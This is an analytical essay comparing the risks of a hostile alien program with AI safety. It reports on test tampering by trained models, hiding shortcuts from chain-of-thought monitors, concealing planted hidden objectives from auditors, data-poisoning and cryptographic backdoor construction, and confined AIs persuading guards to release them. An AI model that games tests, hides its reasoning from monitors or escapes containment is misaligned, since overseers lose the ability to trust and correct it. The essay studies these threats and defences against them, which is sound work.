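*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "loud" civilizations, which expand quickly, last a long time and visibly change the regions they occupy. It estimates that they already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe. Because astronomers see no sign of them, Hanson and colleagues infer that they expand at more than about three quarters of the speed of light. At such speeds, they would occupy a place soon after becoming visible from it.

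This weakens Turchin's argument in two ways. Fast expansion shrinks the region that signals reach before the probes do. And if loud civilizations develop from quiet ones, quiet ones must be scarce too. For even one other quiet civilization to have existed in our galaxy, fewer than about one in 10,000 can ever have turned loud, assuming each lasts a million years.

Both conclusions assume that astronomers can recognise an occupied region. Hanson and colleagues allow that occupied regions may look only subtly different from unoccupied ones, in which case expansion could also be slower. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread without much visible trace, so an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence that space is unoccupied. It still concludes that loud, galaxy-scale civilizations are rare or absent.

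A hidden empire doesn't help Turchin much, though, because his senders want people to notice them. On his account, an infected civilization turns its solar system into a transmitter. The online essay suggests that the senders might aim for listeners who already have computers. Had people received an alien program in the early 1930s, when Karl Jansky first detected radio waves from space, they would have had decades to study it before they could run it. Today it might be on the internet within days. So a clever sender might make its signal too faint for 1930s equipment to detect. This would explain the silence, but it weakens the selection argument that made the signal worrying. According to that argument, most signals come from infected civilizations because they broadcast so much more than others, and senders who hold back have less of that advantage.

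The silence is also evidence against high values of *f*. For a given number of civilizations, the total number of signals is proportional to 1 − *f* + *fk*. If one civilization in ten million is infected, the total doubles, which nobody would notice. If one in a thousand is infected, the sky would hold about 10,000 times as many signals as it would with no infection. A message received in that case would almost certainly be hostile, but people should also have received something by now.

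Other explanations of the silence fit healthy civilizations better than infected ones. *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) argues that rapid technological change could make a civilization detectable for only a few decades, before it moves on to technology that people would not recognise. But there would be no reason for a transmitter built solely to spread a program to stop after a few decades. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) proposes that there are a modest number of civilizations and that none has very advanced technology. The senders would then be within signalling range but unable to travel, as Turchin's argument requires, but they would probably also lack star-powered transmitters, and perhaps the program.

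### Old and peaceful senders

Carl Sagan expected the civilizations we might hear from to be old and peaceful, because aggressive ones would destroy themselves with their weapons. His expectation about their age has good support. *SETI in 2020* (2021), a review of the year's research, credits Kipping and colleagues with a rigorous argument that any contact will be with a species that has had technology for far longer than humans. This holds even if most technological species die young.

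The second half is weaker. Self-destruction removes civilizations that are violent towards their own members, but a species can be peaceful among itself and still treat strangers badly. Turchin compares this to a fox, whose cells cooperate perfectly while it hunts mice. He also discusses Alexander Panov's related idea of "exohumanism", that most civilizations become more protective of life as they develop, and replies that one defector would be enough to do harm. A self-copying program could also outlive its makers, so a transmitter's great age would not show that peaceful people were running it.

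Caballero (2022), in *Estimating the prevalence of malicious extraterrestrial civilizations*, tried to quantify the peaceful view. He counted the countries that had invaded others between 1915 and 2022, weighted them by military spending, and projected the falling frequency of invasions about 260 years forward, to when he expects humanity to be capable of travel to nearby stars. He concluded that 0.0014 percent of civilizations at that stage would invade another. The method is hard to defend because it divides by the number of countries, so a world with the same wars and twice as many states would come out half as dangerous. But suppose his estimate is right, and as many civilizations send harmful programs as would invade. If Turchin is right about the multiplier *k*, more than 99 percent of signals would still be hostile, even though almost all civilizations would be peaceful.

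### Two attempts at a risk estimate

Turchin estimated a 1.62 percent chance that a hazardous alien message would cause human extinction in the twenty-first century, and he claimed accuracy only to within a factor of ten. He reached this figure by multiplying six guesses: a 10 percent chance that civilizations exist within communication range, 90 percent that the attack is technically possible, 50 percent that civilizations able to carry it out exist in the right region of space and time, 50 percent that people find a signal while they are vulnerable, 90 percent that the attack then succeeds, and 80 percent that it kills everyone.

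The online essay uses a different method and gives a lower estimate, 0.1 to 0.2 percent over the next 1,000 years. Its author is 99 percent confident that at least one of the objections succeeds, chiefly fast expansion or the lack of visible aliens, which would make the risk minimal. The author puts the chance of extinction in the remaining 1 percent of cases at 10 to 20 percent, and multiplies the two to get the estimate, which the author calls highly non-robust.

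That warning matters because the estimate depends almost entirely on the 99 percent. At 95 percent the estimate would be 0.5 to 1 percent, and at 99.9 percent it would be 0.01 to 0.02 percent. Nobody has enough evidence about interstellar travel to choose between these figures. One critic of the essay preferred an estimate in the trillionths of a percent. A firm result on how fast probes can travel would change the estimates more than any amount of thought about alien motives.

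### Selection by score

The selection argument doesn't require anyone to want a bad outcome, so it can apply to a trained AI model, which has no hostile sender. Turchin's research program, for example, becomes harmful without anyone intending it. Training also selects, because it strengthens any behaviour that scores well, including cheating.

The same formula applies when a developer trains a model on programming tasks. Suppose the tasks are so hard that an honest attempt passes the automatic tests once in 10,000 tries. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 tampers with the tests instead of solving the task, and that tampering always works. Then *f* is 10⁻⁴ and *k* is 10⁴, and half of the attempts that pass are cheats. Training makes both kinds of success more likely, so the next round starts with more cheating, though nobody intended it. Someone who looked at a few hundred attempts before training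 would probably have seen no cheating.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why selection is most dangerous where honest success is rare and a shortcut reliably works. On easy tasks, where honest attempts pass half the time, the same rate of tampering would produce only one cheat in about 5,000 passes.

Developers choose what to select for, so they can fix the tests and retrain, but they have to notice the problem first, for example by reading a sample of the successful attempts. The company selects again when it decides which version to release. The released version has done well on the company's tests, but it could be either a safe model or one whose faults those tests don't cover.

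### Contributions from strangers

A model can also acquire behaviour that someone other than its developer intended. Developers train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish, so an attacker can plant documents that teach a model something its developer would not want. This is called data poisoning. The aim is often a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

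People used to assume that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the training text, which would be an impractical amount for large models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. These documents were intended to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

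A hundred poisoned documents did not create the backdoor, but 250 did at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of the training text. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their proportion, so the attack does not get harder as training sets grow.

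Gibberish is a nuisance rather than a danger, and Souly and colleagues chose it partly because it is easy to measure before a model has been trained to follow instructions. In smaller experiments, they got similar results with a backdoor that switched a model from English to German when triggered, and with one that made a model comply with harmful requests, although they added the poison for the second at a later stage of training. They did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage survives the later stages, in which developers train a model to be helpful and safe. More training on clean text did gradually weaken the language switch.

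Later studies found opposite effects of model size on how well poisoning survives further training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that harmful behaviour from poisoned text could survive later training on clean data, more strongly in larger models, and that ordinary capability tests did not reveal it. Most of their experiments used far more poisoned text than 250 documents. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested poison made up of public discussion that favoured one name over another, with no trigger. After instruction training, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15 percent.

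The two experiments may disagree because they planted different things. A general preference comes up constantly in later training, so there are many chances to change it, whereas clean data may never contain the trigger for a backdoor. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that a model's sensitivity to poison changes during training and with the model's size, so 250 is unlikely to be the right number for every model. All these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. It seems safe to say that a small group of outsiders can influence a model without its maker's knowledge, but how much harm they could do to a large commercial model is still uncertain.

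### What knowing the maker settles

Provenance, the record of where something came from and who has handled it, is evidence in both cases. For an alien message, it is little more than a direction and perhaps a distance, though even that is useful. Turchin sees no reason to fear this kind of attack from within a few hundred light years, since a hostile neighbour could come in person. But if his argument is right, a signal may not come from its author's home star. It may come from the latest victim's, and the author may have died out a billion years ago in another galaxy.

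AI models also pass from company to company. One company publishes a model's parameters, a second adapts them, and a third, perhaps in another country, builds a product on the result. The name on the product identifies only the third company. A full record would include the original model, the data and scoring used at each stage, and any other models whose outputs served as training data. Investigators who find a fault could then trace other models that may share it, and would know whom to question.

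Knowing who made a model gives us good evidence of what they intended, but much weaker evidence of what the scoring rewarded. The evidence is weaker still for what strangers contributed to the training text, which the maker may never have read.

Some checks on provenance are easy. A company can publish a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole model file, and anyone who downloads the file can repeat the calculation. If the numbers match, nobody has altered the file since the company calculated the checksum. But this check would not detect 250 poisoned documents in the training data, because the company calculates the checksum after training.

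## What inspection can and cannot establish

A record of where a program came from is only a partial guide to what it does, so people will also want to look inside. Inspection means studying an artifact without running it, or studying its inner workings as well as its outputs. Carrigan hoped it would allow scientists to decontaminate a message. Hippke and Learned concluded that a complex message "cannot be decontaminated with certainty". That could mean any of three things:

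- No method works on every program.
- No method works on the particular program that has arrived.
- No method gives enough confidence to act on.

Mathematicians proved the claim about every program long ago, but it is the least useful claim for people who have a single message to assess, because it doesn't tell them whether they can check that message or how sure they could be of the result.

Hippke and Learned don't prove any of the three. Their case is mostly about isolation, because it rests on the claim that no prison can hold a clever program forever. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that people say "impossible" both when they have a mathematical proof and when they mean "I can't see any way to do that". Hippke and Learned's claim is of the second kind. They also write that the technical risks of a complex message are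 "impossible to assess beforehand", yet they judge the overall risk small enough to recommend reading one, so they must think people can have useful confidence without certainty.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can examine any given program and always finish with a correct answer about whether it has that behaviour. Rice's theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it is longer than a thousand lines.

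The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result about halting. Suppose a program called Halts could always determine whether a program P eventually stops when given an input x. Someone could then write a second program, Contrary, which takes a program P and runs Halts to check whether P stops when given its own text. If P stops, Contrary runs forever, and if P doesn't stop, Contrary stops. Given its own text, Contrary would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is a contradiction, so Halts cannot exist.

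Now suppose that someone has a perfect checker for programs that erase the disk. To find out whether some program T stops on an input x, they could write a short wrapper:

1. Run T on x in a simulation that has no access to the disk.
2. Erase the disk.

The wrapper runs program T on input x and then erases the disk, so it reaches the second step only if T stops on x. A perfect checker for disk erasure would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing showed no program can do. The same argument works with any other behaviour in the second step. If a program that does nothing already has the property being checked, the proof uses the opposite property instead.

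A small example shows how little this says about one program. Imagine a program that tries positive whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* greater than 2, and erases the disk if it ever finds

*aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*

A short program could search for counterexamples to Fermat's last theorem and do something harmful only if it found one. Anyone who can program could read it in a minute, but nobody could have been certain it was harmless until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s. Rice's theorem still rules out a general method for deciding whether any given program is harmless, but we can sometimes prove that a particular program is, as we now can with this one.

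Whether a single program is harmful is technically always decidable, because the program is either harmful or harmless, and a one-line program that prints the correct word exists even if nobody knows which word that is. People may still lack a proof. For any fixed, consistent set of mathematical axioms strong enough for arithmetic, some harmless programs cannot be proved harmless from those axioms. But a recipient has no reason to assume at the outset that a given program is one of these.

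### The argument that nobody can contain a superintelligence

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021) applies this mathematics to AI. The paper describes a machine that runs a program R on the state of the world D and acts on the world according to the output. To contain the machine, people need a procedure that stops R when it would harm humans and lets it act otherwise. That procedure needs a function, Harm(R, D), that always correctly determines whether R would harm humans.

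Alfonseca and colleagues then describe HaltHarm, a program that runs an arbitrary program T on an input I and then carries out an instruction that harms people. It has the same structure as the disk-erasing wrapper, with harming people in place of erasing the disk, so the same argument shows that Harm cannot exist. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program, including HaltHarm, and conclude that nobody can compute how to contain one.

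The proof in "Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" is sound, but it shows less than the title suggests. Under the paper's definition, a containment procedure has to let every harmless program run. A procedure that blocked everything would keep people safe from the machine's actions, and so would one that allowed only programs it could prove harmless. Both fail the definition because they would sometimes block a harmless program. The theorem therefore shows that any checker that never lets a harmful program through must sometimes block a harmless one. That could be a serious drawback, but it would not let a superintelligence escape.

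Alfonseca and colleagues also use an example that now counts against their argument. A busy beaver is a very simple machine that writes the most marks on a tape before stopping, among all machines with the same number of internal states. No algorithm can identify busy beavers in general. When they wrote, the best known five-state machine left 4,098 marks after 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had proved that about 40 others never stop. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof that no five-state machine beats that record. People now know which of the roughly 17 trillion five-state machines stop, even though the general problem remains undecidable.

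They anticipate part of this reply. They accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a machine able to help with epidemics or poverty could not be so restricted. They also concede that people run billions of unverified programs every day and are safe "for all practical purposes", but doubt that the same would hold for a superintelligence. That doubt is reasonable, but they acknowledge that computability theory cannot settle it.

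### Programs written to be checked

Checkers that err on the side of caution are in everyday use. Web browsers, for instance, examine some of the programs that web pages send them and refuse any whose structure breaks rules designed to prevent certain errors. They turn away some harmless programs, but this rarely matters because programmers use tools that follow the rules automatically. Yampolskiy agrees that a simple program, such as one that plays tic-tac-toe, is easy to verify from its source code. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and holds that where human survival is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety". That standard would also rule out pointing a radio telescope at the sky, because doing so carries some risk.

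In the 1990s the computer scientist George Necula developed a method for checking programs from strangers. The supplier sends the program with a proof that it obeys a stated rule, and the receiver checks the proof mechanically. Finding a proof may be very hard, but checking it takes only a short program that the receiver can write, so the receiver doesn't have to trust the supplier.

Friendly aliens could attach a proof to their library showing, for example, that the program never writes outside its own block of memory, because that rule is easy to state mathematically. Nobody knows how to state mathematically that a program will not manipulate the people who read its answers. So a proof might show that the library is safe for the computer without showing whether it is safe for its readers.

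Real programs are hard to inspect because there are too many cases to check, rather than because of undecidability. Turing's machines have unlimited memory, whereas a computer with one gigabyte has about 10 to the power of 2.4 billion possible states, and a program running on it without outside input must stop or start repeating itself within that many steps. A language model is simpler still, because it takes a fixed number of calculations to choose each word. An inspector could in principle find out whether any prompt of 1,000 words would make the model produce a certain sentence by trying them all, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts. Inspectors therefore need a faster method, and cryptographers specialise in problems that appear to have no such shortcut.

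### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well when the bank tests it on applications it has kept back. But the company has added a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan by changing the application very slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount.

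The company can build this backdoor with a digital signature, a string of digits that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. It adds a component that treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component takes over the decision. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the altered model behaves differently from the original. It can't do so if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Their existence is an assumption that online banking also depends on.

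The signature backdoor defeats testing, but someone who read the model's code might still recognise the component that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore built another backdoor that survives inspection of every parameter and all the training data. It works in a small network that computes

*h*(*x*) = sign( Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*)) )

An honest trainer draws the numbers in each *gᵢ* at random and then fits the weights *wᵢ* to the data. A dishonest trainer chooses a secret *k* and draws the *gᵢ* so that every product *gᵢ* · *k* is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to an input then shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a circle. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term in the sum changes sign, which changes the output from "refuse" to "approve".

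The rigged numbers look random to anyone without *k*. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that telling them from properly generated ones is at least as hard as certain problems about high-dimensional grids, called lattices, which cryptographers use to design codes that quantum computers should not be able to break. The trainer can use exactly the algorithm and data that the bank asked for, and cheat only when generating random numbers. The backdoor's weakness is that anyone who sees an altered application next to the original can recover *k* by subtracting one from the other.

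Further training by the bank may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a trainer can convert any network into a slightly larger one that gives identical answers and doesn't change under ordinary training by gradient descent.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that the lattice backdoor is undetectable only for a network with a single layer of random features, and presents the result as a proof of concept. The proof does not cover modern language models, which have many layers, all of them trained. An alien sender, though, would have even more freedom than a dishonest company hired to train a network, because it could choose every number in the program without following anyone's training procedure.

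### Removing what nobody has found

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that people can sometimes remove a backdoor they can't detect, even though detection would seem necessary for knowing where to cut and whether the removal had worked. They compare this to washing one's hands. People can't see germs, but washing removes any that are there and does no harm if there are none.

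They start from an old trick for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers on a clock with 100 hours, where 99 + 1 gives 0, but gives wrong answers for a randomly scattered 15 percent of inputs. To find 27 + 45, the user picks a random number, say 61, and asks the program for 27 + 61, which is 88, and 45 − 61, which is 84. The user then asks for 88 + 84, which is 72. This is also the answer to 27 + 45, because the random number cancels out. All three answers are right about 61 percent of the time. The user can make an error very unlikely by repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result, without learning which inputs the program gets wrong.

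A similar method works for a model whose correct answers lie close to a straight line. Say the correct answer is 3*x* + 2, but an attacker has made the model return 999 when *x* is 10. The defender queries the model at two other points, 4 and 7, and gets 14 and 23. The line through these reaches 32 at *x* = 10, which is correct. In a problem with many input variables, the defender has to choose points so that each one on its own is a typical input, which the attacker is unlikely to have corrupted. The defender then repeats the process and takes the median of the results.

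The method can magnify the model's errors. If the model's answers at 4 and 7 are each off by up to 0.1, the estimate at 10 can be off by 0.3. With *n* input variables, the basic method multiplies errors by about 20*n*. But it needs no correctly labelled examples, and the number of model queries doesn't grow with *n*.

These methods work only if the model is accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest sample. The correct answers must also have a suitable mathematical form, such as a line, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree, and the defender must know how ordinary inputs are distributed. Without such structure, answers at other points reveal nothing about the point in question. The 2022 paper had suggested a defence with weaker requirements, which adds random noise to each input and averages the results. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that an attacker can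 defeat it by corrupting all the inputs near the target.

Even with these conditions, the result shows that a defender can remove a backdoor without detecting it. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell a clean model from a backdoored one. A defender who cleans every model doesn't need such a test, as long as the cleaned version comes out essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor.

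Decontaminating an alien program this way would be much harder. Nobody knows of a simple formula that approximates good answers to open-ended questions, so the method doesn't yet apply to language models either. The receivers also have no set of typical questions with correct answers, except where they can check the answer themselves, for instance by building the battery. And the method removes bad behaviour on rare inputs while preserving what the program does on average, so if the program ordinarily tries to win its readers' trust until they give it more power, cleaning would preserve that behaviour.

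### Poisoners have less room to hide

An outsider who poisons a model's training data has much less control than the company that trains the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that such an outsider cannot hide a trigger with the strength of a cryptographic key if only the poisoned examples' labels reveal the trigger during training.

Suppose 250 labelled examples are enough to install a backdoor. The finished model responds to triggers and ignores other inputs, so 250 examples were enough for it to learn the difference. However complex the trigger rule is, a defender with 250 such examples can run the same training and obtain a working copy of it.

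Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using backdoors with secret keys. When the key was a single position in the text, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together. When the key made the rule as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

The defender still needs some triggers, perhaps from a past attack, and Kaneko acknowledges that these are hard to obtain when the trigger is rare or disguised. The result also concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a model has a backdoor. It gives a model's owner some reassurance after an incident but little before one.

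### Audits of models with planted secrets

Mathematics can prove that inspectors will never be able to guarantee certain things, but only practical tests can measure how often they succeed. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran a blind test called an auditing game. They gave a language model descriptions of about fifty invented mistakes in the programs that score answers during training, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these mistakes and to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited mistakes it had read about but had not been trained to exploit, so it seemed to have acquired a general aim of doing whatever the programs would score highly.

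Four teams searched a model for anything worrying without knowing that it had a hidden objective. Three teams had the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only chat with the model and did not find it. Four teams are too few to measure how much access matters, and the exercise doesn't show whether the parameters or the data helped more.

Asking such a model about itself is useless, at least without preparation. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes an experiment on an open version of the game's model, built on Meta's Llama 3.3. When researchers asked the model to review its own answers, it reported none of its cheating. They then trained an add-on that gives the model a second, honest persona for reviewing its work, and switched the add-on off during ordinary tasks. With the add-on, the model reported its cheating and named the scoring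 mistake it had exploited. The mistakes were fictional, so an outsider could not have recognised them by reading the answers.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess to it. Some of these behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost any conversation, while others, such as a secret loyalty to a country, appear only when the right subject comes up. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

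| What the agent could use, besides ordinary conversation | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 35.5% |
| Records of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Many automatically written openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Many samples of the model writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
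| Many samples of the model continuing plain text | 58.0% |

The three best methods work without examining the model's internal activity. Five tools that read or alter that activity raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on one group of models. Those models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. The tools barely helped on models that had learned from sample conversations. Sometimes a tool produced the right evidence but the agent failed to use it.

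This suggests that access to parameters may have mattered less in the auditing game than access to training data, which the AuditBench agent didn't have. The agent also ran on a small model, and a stronger one would probably make better use of the same tools. But the agent had the advantage of knowing that every model had a hidden behavior, so the scores don't measure how often it would report one in a model that had none.

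### When developers penalise what they read

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives inspectors evidence that no other software offers. In 2025 OpenAI had GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, to check whether o3-mini was cheating on programming tasks. According to *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI's paper on the experiment, this can be far more effective than watching only the model's actions. Developers are tempted to go further and penalise the model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating.

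*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts reach a model's written reasoning during training. To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of the run, words associated with cheating became 61 percent less common in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

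Suppose that the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, an increase consistent with the signs in its solutions. It would have mentioned about 89 of them at the start and 80 at the end, so the number it left out would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving slightly, or a great deal if they counted suspicious words. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often, so the penalty is the likely reason it mentioned them less often here.

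Kevin Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that any imperfect monitor creates this problem when its verdicts feed into training. In the simplest case, breaking a rule earns an extra reward *b*, and the monitor catches the violation with probability *p* and imposes a penalty *c*. Breaking the rule pays whenever

*b* > *pc*

Developers hope training will teach the model to respect the rule, but the model can also score well by learning violations for which *p* is low. A better monitor raises *p* for the violations its designers thought of, and Baum expects the model to learn others with further training.

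Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, tried a different use for the monitor. When it detects cheating, their method confines what the model learns from that attempt to a separate set of parameters, instead of punishing the model. The developers delete these parameters after training. This can also stop kinds of cheating that the monitor never detects, presumably because the model had stored related habits in the same place. The method works because the developers decide in advance where unwanted behaviour should go, but so far it has been shown only with small models and simple monitors.

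### What an AI auditor has to work with

The receivers of an alien program would have all of its code, just as an AI auditor with full access has all of a model's parameters. But they would have only the code. An auditor can also search the training data for what might have taught a suspicious behaviour, or compare the model with a copy saved before the behaviour appeared. If the makers cooperate, the auditor can ask what they rewarded, check the answer against their records, and have them retrain the model without the suspect data.

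Makers can also measure how good their auditors are. They can plant faults in similar models, as Anthropic and Sheshadri and colleagues did, and count how many the auditors find. Suppose that experience with similar models suggests a 10 percent chance of a serious hidden fault, and that an audit finds 58 percent of such faults and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to

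0.1 × 0.42 / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5 percent

If the chance of a hidden fault were 10 percent, a clean result from an audit that finds 90 percent of faults would lower it to about 1 percent. This is far from certainty, but people use similar figures to make decisions about aircraft and medicines. The figure would be misleading if the real fault were unlike those planted to test the audit, or if the model had learned to hide from the auditors' particular methods.

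People who received an alien program could not calculate how much confidence to place in an inspection that found nothing. They would have only one specimen, and no related programs with known faults to practise on. They could damage the code themselves and see whether their inspectors noticed, but catching a crude human fault would be weak evidence that they could catch one the senders had designed. They would therefore have to rely on isolation even if the inspectors found nothing.

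## Isolation and its limits

Receivers who cannot learn enough by inspecting a program may still hope to run it where it can do no harm. Isolation means running or storing an artifact with its connections to the outside world cut or narrowed. Hippke and Learned grant the receivers almost every advantage. In their scenario, a small group inside one government holds the only copy of the message and keeps it secret. The group builds a computer in a box on the Moon to run the program, with any safety devices the reader likes, such as fusion bombs that people can set off remotely at any time. Hippke and Learned still conclude that the program will get out.

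### The argument that no prison is perfect

Their reasoning has four steps:

1. The program is of no use unless people converse with it.
2. Conversation turns into trade. The program might offer a cure for cancer and ask for 10 percent more computing capacity, which sounds like a bargain, and no later request is obviously the one to refuse.
3. The guards have needs and sympathies. One may have a dying child. Others may come to believe that the program is in pain, and if word gets out, part of the public may want it freed.
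4. There is therefore some chance of release in any period, and given enough periods the program will get out.

The claim about conversation is too strong. Suppose the receivers give the program a 600-digit product of two large primes and ask for the primes. They can check the answer by multiplying. Only one answer is right, so the program can choose only whether to give it. Some valuable questions are like this, but most questions people would want to ask a galactic library are not. A question about medicine or history has many acceptable answers, and the receivers would not know why the program had picked the one it gave.

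Trade is a more serious problem. Each 10 percent increase is small, but 25 of them would multiply the program's computing capacity by more than ten. The receivers could prevent this by fixing the capacity before they start and refusing to discuss it. The goods they receive would be harder to deal with, because they have to leave the box to be useful. Hippke and Learned ask what people should do if the cure for cancer is a design for microscopic machines that nobody understands. If people build the machines, the box still holds the program, but a new artifact of unknown function is now outside it. In *A for Andromeda*, the computer stood on an isolated base, but its missile still went into service.

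The obvious precaution with the guards is to require several of them to agree before anyone changes anything. If the program had a 1 in 100 chance of persuading any one guard, and release required two, the chance of release would be 1 in 10,000, provided the guards decided independently. But they would hear the same arguments from the same program, so the true chance would be between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100.

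Hippke and Learned also expect the program to be released for political reasons, because a democracy can hardly defy a majority that wants it freed, and dictatorships eventually fall. But a new government that inherited a box on the Moon might well keep it shut. If a majority voted to release the program, that would be a decision, possibly a terrible one, rather than a failure of the box. Releasing it out of pity would also be partly a decision. If the program really could suffer, guards who wanted to help it would not be making a mistake, and the receivers should have considered that possibility before switching it on.

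### How a small risk adds up

The last step is a piece of mathematics, and as stated it is wrong. Let *p*₁ be the chance of release in the first year, *p*₂ the chance in the second year if the program is still inside, and so on. The chance that it is still inside after *n* years is

(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

If the risk of release is 1 percent every year, the chance of no release in a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so the chance of release is about 63 percent. Over a long enough time, the chance of release approaches 100 percent, as Hippke and Learned say.

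But they assume only that the risk in each period is above zero, which isn't enough to make eventual release certain. Suppose the risk starts at 1 percent and halves each year. It never reaches zero, yet the yearly risks 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to only 2 percent, and the chance that the program ever gets out is just under that. Unless release is certain in some single year, it becomes certain in the long run only if the yearly risks add up to infinity.

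| Risk of release | Within 100 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent every year | 63% | 100% |
| 1 percent, then half as much each year | 2% | 2% |
| 1 percent divided by the number of the year | 5% | 100% |
| 1 percent, then twice as much each year | 100% | 100% |
| 1 percent a year, but the run ends after 30 days | 0.08% | 0.08% |

In the third case, release is eventually certain, but its probability would take about 10³⁰ years to reach one half. In the fourth, the probability passes one half within six years.

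Nobody knows which pattern the risk would follow in a real box. It might fall as the keepers found and fixed faults, or rise as the program learned about its keepers and they grew bored. But the keepers control how long the run lasts, since people who can destroy the computer at any time can also set an end date. Hippke and Learned don't explain why the keepers would let the experiment go on forever. Perhaps they would be reluctant to switch off a program on schedule if it had just designed an excellent battery. A laboratory that ran twelve such months in a row would again face a risk of about 1 percent a year.

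Hippke and Learned give no figure for the risk in any period. For the claim that a clever program can talk its way out, they rely on earlier papers about confining AI. Most of that research is reasoning about imagined systems, and it usually concludes that confinement may hold a much more intelligent program for a while but not indefinitely. Yampolskiy likewise calls such restrictions "at best temporary safety measures", and his paper cites Hippke and Learned. The astronomy paper and the computer science paper draw on the same literature, so their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than two.

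### What a narrow channel reveals

Yudkowsky's well-known story *That Alien Message* (2008) suggests that rationing conversation with a confined mind would achieve little. In the story, humans are the confined minds. Stars across the galaxy begin to change brightness, one each second, in a pattern that carries a binary message. The first part is 4,194,304 bits long and takes about a month and a half to arrive. The next comes ten years later. The humans have an average IQ of 140 and put nearly all their scientific talent into the problem, and after three parts they have worked out much of the physics of the senders' universe. They come to believe that their own universe is a simulation running on the senders' computer, and that the senders are slow and not very intelligent. The humans' escape takes half a billion years of their own time but three days of the senders' time, and the senders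 never suspect anything.

Yudkowsky accepts that one bit of data cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. But 33 yes-or-no answers that each halve the possibilities are enough to single out one person among eight billion. Keepers who think a few lines of text reveal almost nothing may be giving away a good deal about themselves.

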